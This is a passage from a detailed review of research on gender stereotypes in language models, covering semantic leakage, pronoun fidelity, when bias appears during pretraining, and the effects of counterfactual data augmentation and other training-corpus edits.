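Modern models use much more of the preceding text, so they lose such clues less often. But their predictions are still guesses when the training data contains few examples, so the number of examples matters as well as the ratio. Valentini and colleagues give a formula for the statistical uncertainty of an association. For the invented corpus, with 90 female and 30 male nurses, the formula gives a plausible range of about 4 to 9 for the true factor. An occupation with 9 women and 3 men would have the same factor of 6, but a plausible range of 1.6 to 22.

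Older models used an explicit formula for rare contexts. In Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which Malagutti and colleagues review, the estimate for a specific context is a weighted average of the estimates from its own counts and from those of a more general context. Suppose all four mentions of a rare occupation are of women. The counts alone would give "she" a probability of 100%, but if half the weight goes to the corpus as a whole, where women are a third of the mentions, the estimate falls to 67%. A neural network has no such formula, and its predictions for a rare word draw on words it treats as similar. For a rare engineering job, these are other engineering jobs, most of which occur mainly with "he".

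People who appear less often in the training data also tend to appear in fewer kinds of situations. The 90 male engineers in the invented corpus might inspect bridges, miss deadlines and retire, while the 10 women might all come from three articles about the shortage of women in engineering. A model trained on this text has little basis for predicting "she" in a sentence about a bridge inspection, beyond the fact that some engineers are women. Doubling the weight of the text about women does not help, because it only repeats the same three articles.

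It is hard to say how much this matters for gender, because the best evidence on rarity concerns other things. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in training. Unlike a birthday, an obscure engineer's gender can be guessed from a pattern, so one would expect the errors to follow the association between occupation and gender. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) tested how well models answer questions about a passage that mentions Arabic or Western names and foods. The models did poorly on many items that appeared fewer than ten times in pretraining, especially Arabic ones, and best on those that appeared roughly 1,000 to 100,000 times. They also struggled with the most frequent items, so more mentions do not always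 help.

### The evidence from word vectors

Researchers first saw gender associations spread between similar words in word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. The vector for "midwife" can end up close to the one for "she" partly because "midwife" appears near some of the same words as "nurse", even if few sentences contain both "midwife" and "she".

*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2016) takes its title from an analogy completed by word vectors trained on news articles. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) measured how much closer each occupation was to female words than to male words, and found that this difference tracked women's share of the occupation in the United States. Garg and colleagues (2018) made the same comparison using text from successive decades of the twentieth century. The associations shifted as women's share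 of each occupation changed, which supports the idea that a model trained on old text learns about the workforce of that time.

These results showed that a program can learn the gender make-up of the workforce from word patterns alone, but they did not show how much of that information came from direct counts. Valentini and colleagues repeated the occupation test on Wikipedia with two kinds of vectors and with their count-based measure of association. The correlation with women's share of each occupation was 0.71 for both kinds of vectors and 0.69 for the counts. For common occupations, then, the vectors matched women's share only slightly better than simple counts did. But the test excluded words that occurred fewer than 100 times, for which borrowing from neighbours should matter most.

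### Walking past a cosmetics store

If a model predicts from whatever resembles the present context, a gendered word might change its prediction about a person unrelated to that word. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) named this effect semantic leakage. In the title example, GPT-4o was given a prompt saying that a man likes yellow, and it made him a school bus driver. One could defend this as a crude inference about the man, since tastes and jobs are sometimes related.

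Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that defence by describing one person's taste and asking about another person. For example, they told nine models that Henry likes koalas and asked for Michael's favourite food. The researchers checked whether the answer was closer in meaning to "koalas" than the answer given when the prompt didn't mention Henry. It was closer more often than chance in every model, and in four of the nine the effect was stronger when the two people were different than when they were the same.

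The researchers then applied the idea to gender. They collected 124 concepts with a stereotyped gender, such as nail salons, hardware stores, ballet, wrestling and nursing, and confirmed each label with word vectors. They added 21 neutral concepts, such as a coffee shop. Each of the 145 concepts appears in eight sentences, which makes 1,160 prompts. In four of the sentences a person engages with the concept ("Someone shopped at a cosmetics store"), and in the other four it is only nearby ("Someone walked past a cosmetics store"). Each prompt has a matched control with a generic phrase in place of the concept, such as "Someone shopped at some store" or "Someone was walking down the street".

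For four base models, the researchers measured the probabilities of female words such as "She" and male words such as "He" immediately after each sentence. They then subtracted the log-odds after the control from the log-odds after the test sentence, which cancels the model's overall lean and leaves the association, as in the decomposition above. Positive numbers in the table indicate a shift toward the stereotyped gender.

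| Base model | Person engages with the concept | Concept is merely nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.66 |

A shift of 0.66 multiplies the odds of the stereotyped pronoun by 1.9, and a shift of 0.81 multiplies them by 2.2. Saying that someone walked past the store therefore produces about four-fifths of the shift produced by saying they shopped there. When the concepts were only nearby, the shift averaged over the four models went in the stereotyped direction for 119 of the 124 concepts.

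The effect also appears in what models write. When the researchers asked all nine models for the person's likely gender, feminine concepts that were merely nearby raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, a nearby concept shifted the answers 73% as much as one the person engaged with.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their controls are imperfect. Nearby neutral concepts also moved the odds toward "she", by 0.11 to 0.23 depending on the model. Feminine concepts seem to have roughly twice the effect of masculine ones, and part of that difference probably comes from this shift. The four models in the table are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the only large commercial model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is an older one from 2025.

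Whether the shift is a mistake depends on what the model is predicting. A novelist who mentions that a character walks past a cosmetics store may well be writing about a woman, and a model that minimises its loss on novels should learn this. But walking past the store is almost no evidence of a real person's gender, so a shift that predicts text accurately could still mislead someone who uses the model to draw conclusions about real people.

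### Which pronoun a model falls back on

The cosmetics store prompts never state the person's gender. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that do give the pronoun. One sentence uses "they" for a technician, the next uses "she" for a customer, and the model has to choose the technician's pronoun in the last sentence. People make almost no errors on this task. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was right 83% of the time when the sentence about the customer was left out, and 51% of the time when it was included.

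The researchers first recorded which pronoun each of ten instruction-tuned models chose for 60 occupations when the text gave no clue about the person's gender. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for every occupation, even nurse. The larger OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for nearly all of them, including firefighter and machinist, but "he" for a few, such as carpenter and plumber. Llama 3.1 70B mostly chose "they", but "she" for nurses, secretaries and teachers. Eight of the ten models chose "she" for nurses.

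A model's default pronoun reflects both its overall lean toward "he" or "she" and the gender it associates with the occupation. OLMo-2-1B may well associate nursing with women but lean toward "he" strongly enough to hide that association. Two models from the same family have opposite defaults, which also suggests that corpus totals alone don't determine the overall lean. Instruction tuning or the test's multiple-choice format may have contributed.

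A model's default pronoun is also a poor predictor of its errors. OLMo-2-7B defaults to "she" almost everywhere, but in the test with the customer it was right 99% of the time when the answer was "he" and 33% of the time when the answer was "she".

The researchers tested three explanations for how a model chooses a pronoun. It might retrieve the pronoun the text used for the technician, repeat the most recent pronoun, or use the one it associates with technicians. They copied parts of the model's internal activity from one sentence into another and checked whether the answer changed as it would under each explanation. They did this in six models and found activity that fits all three explanations in each one. A weighted combination of the three reproduced the pronoun probabilities of all ten models with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match.

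When Trinley and colleagues removed both recency and stereotype from the combination, the similarity fell to 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B but stayed above 0.86 for the other nine models. Their conclusion that these two factors contribute the most therefore seems too strong. The measure gives high scores too easily to rank the three factors with much confidence.

Attention heads carry information from earlier words to the word the model is predicting, and a model has hundreds of them. In OLMo-2-1B, switching off the 11 heads that mattered most for linking an occupation to its pronoun cut accuracy from 94% to 16% on 50 test items, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by 7 points. Llama 3.1 8B was an exception: accuracy fell by only 4 points, no more than with random heads. Repeating the latest pronoun usually involves many heads, each with a small effect, although in Qwen2.5-7B switching off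 a single one raised accuracy from 46% to 90%.

The researchers believe that the heads that retrieve a pronoun stated in the text also supply the stereotypical one, because the model's internal activity overlaps in the two cases. They did not test this directly by switching off the heads in sentences where only the stereotype could supply an answer. If they are right, deleting these heads to remove the stereotype would also damage the model's ability to use the right pronoun for a nurse the text has identified as a man.

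Clues about gender in the text can counteract the stereotype, and some languages have more of them. Mewes and colleagues found less pronoun bias in German than earlier work had found in English. They attribute this to German grammar, which marks gender on articles and nouns, so the clue appears several times before the pronoun.

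## When during pretraining do gender stereotypes appear?

Researchers can find out when a model acquires gender stereotypes by testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. The models they have followed most closely develop a gender skew within the first 1 or 2% of training. It is less clear whether the skew then settles, since some scores level off and others keep changing until late in training.

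Studies of when gender stereotypes appear during pretraining are recent. Lu and colleagues reported in 2018 that gender bias grows as a model's loss falls. But *Pythia* (2023), which introduced a family of models with public checkpoints, still described how biases develop during training as almost entirely unknown.

### A small network trained on Wikipedia

Van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, followed a small model throughout its training. It was an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory of the text. The researchers trained it on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia for 40 epochs, or passes through the text. They repeated the training with three random seeds, which are numbers that determine random choices such as a model's starting parameters.

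The LSTM first looks up each word's embedding, which here has 650 numbers. The researchers tested whether a simple classifier could use these numbers to classify words such as "son" and "daughter" as male or female. On words held back for testing, it was right about 85% of the time after the LSTM's first training epoch and 93% after the third. One of the 650 numbers came to hold most of this information. A classifier that used only that number performed at chance early on but reached about 90% accuracy after four epochs.

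The researchers describe three phases. During formation, which lasts for the first 30% of the first epoch, the number that best indicates gender keeps changing. During consolidation, the model has settled on one number and gradually rearranges its embeddings around it. Specialisation begins after about three epochs, when the signal grows stronger. Only the end of formation marks an abrupt change, so the boundary between consolidation and specialisation is partly a matter of judgement.

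The dominant number mainly separates female words from all other words, while information identifying male words is spread over the other 649. The researchers connect this with a male default. If a model predicts male words unless there is evidence for a female one, a clear female signal is more useful than a clear male one.

They then measured how far 54 occupations lay toward the male or female side of the embeddings. The average distance grew fastest in the first half of the first epoch (about 45 million words) and levelled off in the last 20 epochs. "Nurse", which occurs 783 times in the corpus, moved to the female side earlier than "receptionist", which occurs 66 times, although both ended up there. At first, a word's frequency was the best predictor of an occupation's score.

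The correlation between these scores and US labour statistics grew later in the first epoch. It reached about 0.4, or 0.5 in the revised analysis in van der Wal's 2026 thesis. An association computed by counting gendered words near each occupation in the corpus correlates with the same statistics at only 0.33. The network may have learned more about the workforce than these counts capture, perhaps by generalizing from similar occupations. With only 54 occupations, though, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

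The researchers tested whether the embeddings affect the rest of the model by comparing sentences such as "A janitor is playing the guitar" with versions about a man and a woman. If the model's internal summary of the janitor sentence is closer to the one about the man, "janitor" gets a male score. These scores fluctuated widely during the first epoch, after which their average stayed about the same. At the end of training, their correlation with the embedding scores was 0.60, or 0.48 using the rank correlation used in the thesis.

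The effect on whole sentences is small. Van der Wal's thesis reports an average difference in similarity of about 0.01, where identical sentences would score 1. The original paper had reported 0.3. The test also doesn't directly measure how the model behaves in practical applications, since it compares the model's internal states rather than what it writes or decides.

An experiment gives stronger evidence than the correlation alone that the embeddings cause this sentence-level bias. The researchers found the direction in the embeddings that best separates male from female words, deleted it, and repeated this several times. Three rounds reduced the sentence-level bias with little damage to word prediction, but further rounds did more damage. The procedure worked much better on the finished model than on the copy saved after the first epoch, probably because information about gender had become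 more concentrated.

The first round affected male and female associations differently. In the embeddings, it weakened the female associations of jobs such as nurse but strengthened the male associations of jobs such as mechanic. In the sentence test, it mainly weakened the male associations, and the researchers could not explain why. A developer who checked only the average score would miss these differences.

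### BERT and RoBERTa scores that keep moving

In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) studied checkpoints from one training run of RoBERTa and five runs of BERT with different seeds. Both models' training corpora include many books. For each of 923 professions, Tang and Jiang divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she" in a sentence such as "___ is a nurse".

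They looked for changes in the second half of training, when the loss was barely improving. For RoBERTa, this was the last 500,000 of 1 million steps (parameter updates). They measured how much each profession's ratio varied by dividing the ratio's standard deviation by its average. The result was 0.21 for the most stable profession and 0.95 for the least stable.

If a profession's average ratio were 4, a variation of 0.21 would mean the ratio typically stayed between about 3.2 and 4.8. With a variation of 0.95, the standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so the model could strongly favour "he" at one checkpoint and hardly favour it at another.

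Some of this movement comes from the model's overall tendency to favor "he" or "she". Tang and Jiang tried to remove this tendency with a baseline like Kurita and colleagues'. But they estimated the baseline from a single sentence, and it was unstable, so the correction may have added noise. The relative positions of the professions were steadier, with correlations above 0.80 between some pairs of checkpoints.

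The researchers found almost no relation between how common a profession is and how much its score fluctuates. This is weak evidence, because they took the frequencies from Google's collection of books published between 1700 and 2000 rather than from the models' training text.

The random seed also had a large effect on the scores. Across the professions, scores from two BERT runs with different seeds typically correlated at only about 0.60, so one run's scores account for roughly a third of the variation in another's. Tang and Jiang had averaged each run's later checkpoints, which should cancel much of the short-term fluctuation, so the differences between seeds are probably lasting.

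This is a problem for studies that test only one copy of a model. Suppose researchers retrain BERT on edited text and find that its ratio for "engineer" falls from 6 to 4. The edit could have caused the drop, but so could the seed or the point at which they stopped training. To separate these explanations, they would need to train with several seeds on both the original and the edited text, and score several neighbouring checkpoints from each run. The problem is most serious for claims about a single occupation, since averages over hundreds of occupations should be more stable.

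### Later models and more seeds

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide a much larger set of repeated runs in *PolyPythias*. They trained Pythia models, which predict the next word, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. The training corpus is the Pile, a collection of English documents containing about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

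Between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, the models started to learn grammatical gender agreement, such as using "herself" for a woman. Over the same steps, they began to prefer male words to female ones much more often in a test. At step 1,000, only 0.7% of the way through training, they had barely begun to do better than chance on other tasks. The shift toward male words fits the earlier finding that models learn overall word frequencies first, since "he" is generally more common than "she" in public datasets. It is therefore better evidence of base-rate skew than of associations with particular jobs.

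Scores on the gender part of CrowS-Pairs rose at around the same time, but less sharply. Accuracy on ordinary tasks varied much less between seeds than these scores did, except in two of the fifty runs, where training became unstable. The researchers attribute the variation in bias scores to small, poorly written benchmarks rather than to real differences between the models.

Van der Wal's thesis leaves open the possibility that the seed actually influences which biases a model learns. It also proposes checking a bias score by comparing checkpoints after 99% and 100% of training. The parameters hardly change in between, so a large difference in the score would suggest that the score is unreliable. The fluctuations in BERT and RoBERTa are harder to interpret because they cover half of the training, so the models themselves have more time to change.

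The thesis also repeats parts of the LSTM study with five BERT runs and the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Both are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. No single number in either model's embeddings captures gender as well as one does in the LSTM's, and a classifier needs up to 10% of the numbers in each embedding to identify gender accurately.

The correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in whole sentences also changes differently in the two transformers. It rises in Pythia from 0.27 after 0.7% of training to 0.57 at the end, but falls in BERT from 0.55 after 1% of training to 0.34 at the end. The timing of the LSTM's three phases therefore doesn't predict the timing in other models well. However, in the transformers too, deleting gender from the embeddings seems to work best when the gender information is most concentrated, whether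 early or late in training.

Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, found a much later change in a larger Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on the same corpus. They turned WinoBias sentences into questions about a person's gender, with the answers "male", "female" and "not specified". Until about step 80,000, or 56% of the way through training, the model did about equally well whether the right answer was "male" or "female". After that, it became more accurate and more confident on the "male" questions. The gap on their error measure rose from 0.05 at step 80,000 to 0.73 at the end of training.

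An older score, the share of stereotypical answers, barely moved over the same period. Late in training, the model probably improved unevenly at answering these questions rather than learning a new association between men and certain jobs. Patel and colleagues suggest stopping training at step 80,000, which would lower accuracy on a word-prediction test by 1.7%. But they followed only one training run of this model, so the best stopping point could change with another seed. They also warn that stopping there could worsen other kinds of bias.

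None of these results shows when a model starts to ignore a clear statement of someone's gender, which would be the strongest sign of over-generalisation. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) addresses this with a BERT model trained from scratch on Dutch text. The paper measures, at successive checkpoints, how well the model separates male from female words and whether cues in the sentence can override its learned gender associations.

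### Does the model, the score or the seed explain the disagreement?

The studies measured different things at different times, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

| Study | Model and corpus | What the score measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Birth of Bias* | LSTM, English Wikipedia | average gender association of 54 occupations in the embeddings | grows fastest in the first 1–2% of training, later levels off |
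| Tang and Jiang | BERT and RoBERTa, corpora that include books | ratio of "he" to "she" for each of 923 professions | fluctuates throughout the second half |
| *PolyPythias* | Pythia, 14 to 410 million parameters, the Pile | preference for male words | jumps in the first 1% |
| Patel and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters, the Pile | gap between "male" and "female" answers | opens after about 56% |

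Tang and Jiang looked for fluctuations only in the second half of training, so their results are compatible with an early rise in bias. The studies disagree about whether bias levels off afterwards.

Masked-word prediction alone does not seem to explain the fluctuations, because Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, found that a small BERT-like model picked up bias early, after which the bias stayed steady. But they averaged over two whole benchmarks, while Tang and Jiang followed professions one by one.

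This difference in scoring could explain much of the disagreement. If the scores of 54 occupations each fluctuated independently by 0.5, their average would fluctuate by only about 0.07 (0.5 divided by the square root of 54). The average could look flat while the scores for "nurse" and "mechanic" were still changing. Shifts in the model's overall lean would not cancel out, because they move all the occupations together.

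Scores also depend on which part of the model they come from. The LSTM's embedding scores were smoother than its sentence scores during the first epoch. Van der Wal's thesis cites similar evidence that gender bias scores for older word embeddings agree closely across random seeds, while scores for BERT do not. A word's embedding is the same in every sentence, but the probability of "he" or "she" depends on the whole network and the exact wording.

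The training schedule may also have contributed to the LSTM's plateau. The researchers reduced the size of the parameter updates at epoch 20, and the embedding scores levelled off over the next 20 epochs. Smaller updates would slow any change in the scores, even if the model had more to learn about occupations.

RoBERTa's scores changed within a single run, so differences between seeds cannot explain the change. Those differences do limit what we can learn about a corpus from one run. If two BERT models trained on the same text rank different jobs as most male, the text alone did not determine the ranking.

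## Do stereotypes change when the training text is changed?

When researchers swap the pronouns in part of a model's training text and train the model again, its gender stereotypes usually weaken, but some bias remains. These experiments are the best evidence that the text itself produces the stereotypes. They also suggest that models learn about gender from more than pronouns. Weaker evidence suggests that edits meant to help one group change what a model predicts about others.

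### Why correlation is not enough

In Wikipedia, "nurse" appears mostly near female words, and word vectors trained on Wikipedia associate nursing with women. The pronouns near "nurse" may cause the association, but a model could instead learn it from the maternity wards and women's names that articles about nurses also mention. Comparing two corpora doesn't isolate the effect of pronouns either. A model trained on Hacker News might well favour "he" more than one trained on novels, but the two kinds of text also differ in subject and style.

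To test whether changing the training text changes a model's stereotypes, researchers load a checkpoint and resume pretraining on the same documents in the same order, with only the pronouns altered. They then compare the resulting model with one trained on the original text. A consistent difference between the two must come from the altered pronouns, because everything else is the same.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) counts a property of the training text as a cause of a model's behaviour if changing the property in a controlled way changes the behaviour. A larger change in behaviour means a stronger cause. By this definition, pronouns can be one of several causes of a stereotype, and the stereotype does not have to disappear when the pronouns are changed.

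They also found that repeating the same stretch of training, from the same checkpoint and on the same text, gives slightly different results each time. They attribute this to how the software divides the work among many processors. Comparing only one pair of runs can therefore be misleading, even when both use the same random seed.

### Counterfactual data augmentation

The best-known way to change the training text is counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), introduced in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018). CDA adds a copy of each training sentence with every gendered word swapped for its counterpart. For example, if the text contains "The doctor ran because he is late", CDA adds "The doctor ran because she is late".

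The invented corpus from earlier had 90 female and 30 male mentions of nurses, and 10 female and 90 male mentions of engineers. After CDA, it has 120 of each for nurses and 100 of each for engineers. The odds of "she" are then 1 to 1 for both jobs, so CDA removes both the model's overall lean and its association between gender and job. Giving the text about women more weight can correct only the overall lean.

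To augment real text, Lu and colleagues swapped gendered words using a list of pairs such as "he" and "she", "actor" and "actress", and "king" and "queen". "Her" can become either "him" or "his", so the software needs to know its grammatical role. They also left a gendered word unchanged if it referred to someone with a proper name, to avoid phrases such as "King Elizabeth". Named people therefore keep their gender, and since many people in news reports are named, the counts after augmentation are less even than in the invented example.

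Lu and colleagues tested CDA on systems that resolve pronouns, including one trained on about 2,400 labelled documents. They measured the difference between how strongly the system linked an occupation to "he" and to "she", and averaged the size of this difference over many occupations. CDA reduced the average from 3.00 to 1.03. It did not reduce accuracy on ordinary text, where the F1 score went from 67.2 to 67.4.

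Some of the remaining bias probably came from the system's pretrained word vectors, which were learned from text that CDA had not altered. When the researchers also removed gender from the vectors of neutral words, the average bias fell to 0.51. Without CDA, the same change reduced it only to 2.03.

The test is easy for the remedy to pass, because both swap the same kinds of words. The system was also trained for one task on a small set of documents, so the result doesn't show whether altered text would have a similar effect when pretraining a language model.

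### Feminine pronouns at the end of pretraining

*Pythia* reports an early attempt to test whether changing the training text changes a model's stereotypes. The researchers went back to a checkpoint and repeated the last 21 billion of about 300 billion training tokens, or 7%, with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. They did this for models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion model, they also tried changing the pronouns in the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%.

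This differs from CDA, which leaves as many uses of "he" as of "she". Here "he" disappears, while nouns such as "father" stay unchanged. The change also came late in training, when updates to the parameters were relatively small.

The researchers turned WinoBias into a multiple-choice test. In one item, a mover greets a librarian, and the model has to pick "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian". The score is the share of answers that fit the stereotype, so 50% means no bias. Training on the altered text lowered the score for models of every size, and the drop was greater in larger models. During this training, the largest model went from favouring stereotypical answers to favouring anti-stereotypical ones.

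Part of this drop could reflect a change in the overall lean. A model that learned from the altered text to answer "her" to every question would be right about every librarian and wrong about every mover, so it would score a perfect 50% on a test with equal numbers of both. It could still associate moving with men, but too weakly to overcome its lean toward "her". The largest model scored below 50%, which a uniform lean cannot cause on a balanced test, so it must have become more likely to choose "her" for jobs associated with men than for jobs associated with women.

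The researchers also tested the models on the gender items from a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. The share of stereotyped sentences to which the models gave a higher probability fell at every model size, again most clearly in the larger models. Accuracy on a general test of word prediction barely changed, so the models had not simply become worse at English.

The larger models had more bias to begin with on CrowS-Pairs but less on WinoBias. *Pythia* suggests that larger models learn the correlations in their corpus more thoroughly, which would explain the first result, and that they learn more complex relationships between jobs and pronouns, which would explain the second. Both explanations are guesses made after seeing the results, and they imply opposite effects of model size. The effect of changing the pronouns is better established than the effect of size, since bias scores fell on both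 tests.

### Changing only the documents about stereotyped jobs

Nadkarni and colleagues worked with two OLMo 2 models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their change was more targeted, because they altered only documents that mention an occupation the model had shown bias about.

The researchers started with 783 pairs of sentences from WinoBias. The sentences in each pair differ only in the pronoun's gender, such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he". They asked the model which of the two people the pronoun referred to, and kept the pairs where it was right when the correct answer fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not.

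They then searched a short stretch of the training text for documents that mention the occupations. For occupations associated with men, they changed all the masculine pronouns in those documents to feminine ones, and for occupations associated with women they did the reverse. They used a grammar program to determine whether "his" should become "her" or "hers". Finally, they retrained the model on the altered stretch three times.

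| Model | Stereotype targeted | Test pairs | Documents altered | Tokens altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | male occupations | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| 1 billion | female occupations | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 7 billion | male occupations | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | female occupations | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The gap in accuracy between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences narrowed in all four cases. The smaller model was more biased and improved more. But the changes removed only part of the bias, even though the researchers had altered every matching document in that stretch of the training text.

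This test is harder to pass by accident than the one in *Pythia* because the possible answers are occupations, not pronouns. To score better, a model has to link "she" more readily to developers in particular, and simply producing "she" more often would not improve its score. The result is therefore better evidence about associations than about a model's overall lean toward one pronoun.

The choice of items could have exaggerated the improvement. They were selected because, at one checkpoint, the model got every stereotypical sentence right and every anti-stereotypical one wrong, so the accuracy gap started at 100 points. Some of those errors would have been due to chance and would tend to disappear after any further training. To account for this, Nadkarni and colleagues also retrained the model on the original text and compared the results with those from the altered text.

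Two other weaknesses remain. The samples for the larger model are very small; with 18 pairs, a single changed answer moves the accuracy by more than 5 points. The researchers also intervened early in pretraining, between steps 5,500 and 6,000 for the smaller model and between steps 2,000 and 2,150 for the larger one, and the effect might fade as the model trains on more unaltered text.

### Why some of the bias remains

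The simplest explanation is that the models had already been trained on other text about the same occupations. Nadkarni and colleagues altered one short stretch of the training and left the skewed text before it unchanged.

An experiment on facts in the same paper points to further explanations. The researchers picked facts that a model had learned during a particular stretch of training, such as the capital of France. They then replaced every document in that stretch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", and did the same for the other facts. The models still scored 31 to 67 percentage points higher than they would have by always giving the most common answer. They failed to learn the facts only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either word, which was 17% to 44% of all documents.

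The models could have pieced a fact together from several documents, or learned it from words they treat as similar. If stereotypes work the same way, a model could learn to associate nursing with women from text that never puts "nurse" and "she" together, and editing the pronouns near "nurse" would not prevent this.

Bartl and Leavy, in *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, took the idea further by removing all gendered pronouns from a corpus of about 250 million tokens of news, web text and Wikipedia. Their software changed "he" and "she" to "they" and replaced 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "fireman" with "firefighter". They trained one set of word vectors on the original text and another on the rewritten text.

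The association between gendered words and stereotypical professions fell only from 0.97 to 0.76. Even this may overstate the change, because the effect size, which accounts for how widely individual scores vary, barely changed (from 1.49 to 1.48). A classifier still correctly sorted 96% of the words that the original vectors associated with men or women, down from 98%. First names and words such as "grandfather" presumably carried much of the information that the pronouns had carried.

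Bartl and Leavy chose word vectors, which are much simpler than today's models, because they could afford to train them from scratch. The cost of pretraining is an obstacle throughout this research, and explains why Nadkarni and colleagues altered only short stretches of text and why few studies compare several kinds of change.

### The BabyLM experiments and their controls

Trhlik and colleagues used a small model like those trained for BabyLM, a research competition in which teams train models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard or read. The corpus includes speech addressed to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia. Pretraining their BERT-like model from scratch took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, so they could run several experiments with controls.

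Male terms make up 2.07% of the BabyLM corpus and female terms 1.03%. In the researchers' reconstruction of BERT's corpus, the shares are 1.83% and 1.30%. The researchers measured bias by averaging scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and performance by averaging scores on three tests of grammar and general knowledge.

The researchers first tried counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), adding a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered term. This made the corpus about 59% larger. The resulting model learned more slowly at first than the model trained on the original corpus, but it nearly caught up later and had clearly less bias.

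The larger corpus might have caused this improvement regardless of gender. Trhlik and colleagues trained all their models for the same number of steps, so the model trained on more text saw each sentence about 13 times instead of 20. It might therefore have learned less of everything, including stereotypes. This is plausible because bias and performance tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.83 across nine BabyLM models.

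The control corpus was enlarged by the same number of sentences, but with random duplicates instead of swapped copies. Training on it lowered performance as much as CDA did but reduced bias only a little. This rules out the larger corpus, the repetition and the slower learning as the main reasons for CDA's effect. Repeating the CDA run with four random seeds gave similar results, so the lower bias did not depend on one particular seed.

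In another experiment, a separate language model rewrote the corpus more thoroughly. It went through short passages and changed the gender or race of someone mentioned, for example turning a girl called Catherine into a boy called Cameron. The model altered 85% of the passages, nearly always by changing gender. It made people non-binary slightly more often than it made them women or men, so this is one of the few experiments that go beyond swapping two genders.

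Rewriting reduced bias more than CDA did, probably in part because the rewriting model also changed names, which a list of word pairs leaves alone. Performance also rose slightly. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have tidied up badly written sentences, which could explain the gain. The study had no control for the rewriting itself, such as a corpus that the same model had rewritten without changing anyone's gender or race.

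Trhlik and colleagues also tested the effect of removing toxic text. Classifiers labelled 3.39% of the sentences in the corpus as toxic or hateful, a surprisingly high share for text meant to resemble what children hear. When the researchers deleted these sentences, bias fell considerably and performance dropped slightly. When they instead deleted the same number of non-toxic sentences, performance dropped just as much but bias fell less, so the loss of text alone does not explain the larger fall in bias.

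It does not show which feature of the toxic sentences matters. Such sentences probably mention women and ethnic minorities more often than random sentences do, so deleting them also removes text about those groups. A stricter control would delete non-toxic sentences that mention the same groups equally often.

In another run, the researchers had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, and this reduced bias surprisingly little. They suspect that the large model introduced its own biases into the text. The offensive wording may also matter less than what the sentences say about people, which a polite paraphrase would preserve.

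It is uncertain how far these results apply to larger models. Trhlik and colleagues compared how the small model and BERT responded to existing methods for reducing bias, and reported a correlation of 0.98. But they tried only about eight methods, and they calculated the correlation using whichever weighting of bias and performance made the two models look most alike. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

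The bias score also cannot show whether the model's associations between women, men and particular jobs changed, because it averages items about gender, race, religion and other subjects, and many of the items are poorly written. The experiment on OLMo 2 is more informative on that question, despite its small samples.

### Side effects of cleaning the data

An average can also hide changes that go in opposite directions. Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, looked for such changes by scoring stereotypes about six groups separately: women, men, Black people, white people, Christians and Muslims. They altered English Wikipedia in three ways:

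- removing sentences that a classifier flagged as stereotypes about one group
- removing every sentence that mentioned the group
- swapping references to groups, for example "female" and "male"

They trained two small models, TinyBERT (14 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), on the altered text. In some runs they pretrained the model from scratch, and in others they continued training an existing one. They repeated most of the runs with only 5% of Wikipedia.

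The score for the targeted group usually fell, but the researchers also report that scores for other groups often shifted unpredictably. The table shows TinyBERT's StereoSet scores after pretraining on the full Wikipedia. A score of 50 is neutral, and higher scores mean more stereotyping.

| Training text | Women | Men | Black people | White people | Christians | Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
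| Unaltered | 51.5 | 51.8 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 64.3 |
| Without stereotypes about men | 51.9 | 49.6 | 56.5 | 53.6 | 60.2 | 60.8 |
| Without any mention of men | 50.5 | 45.9 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| With genders swapped | 49.6 | 49.6 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 64.4 |

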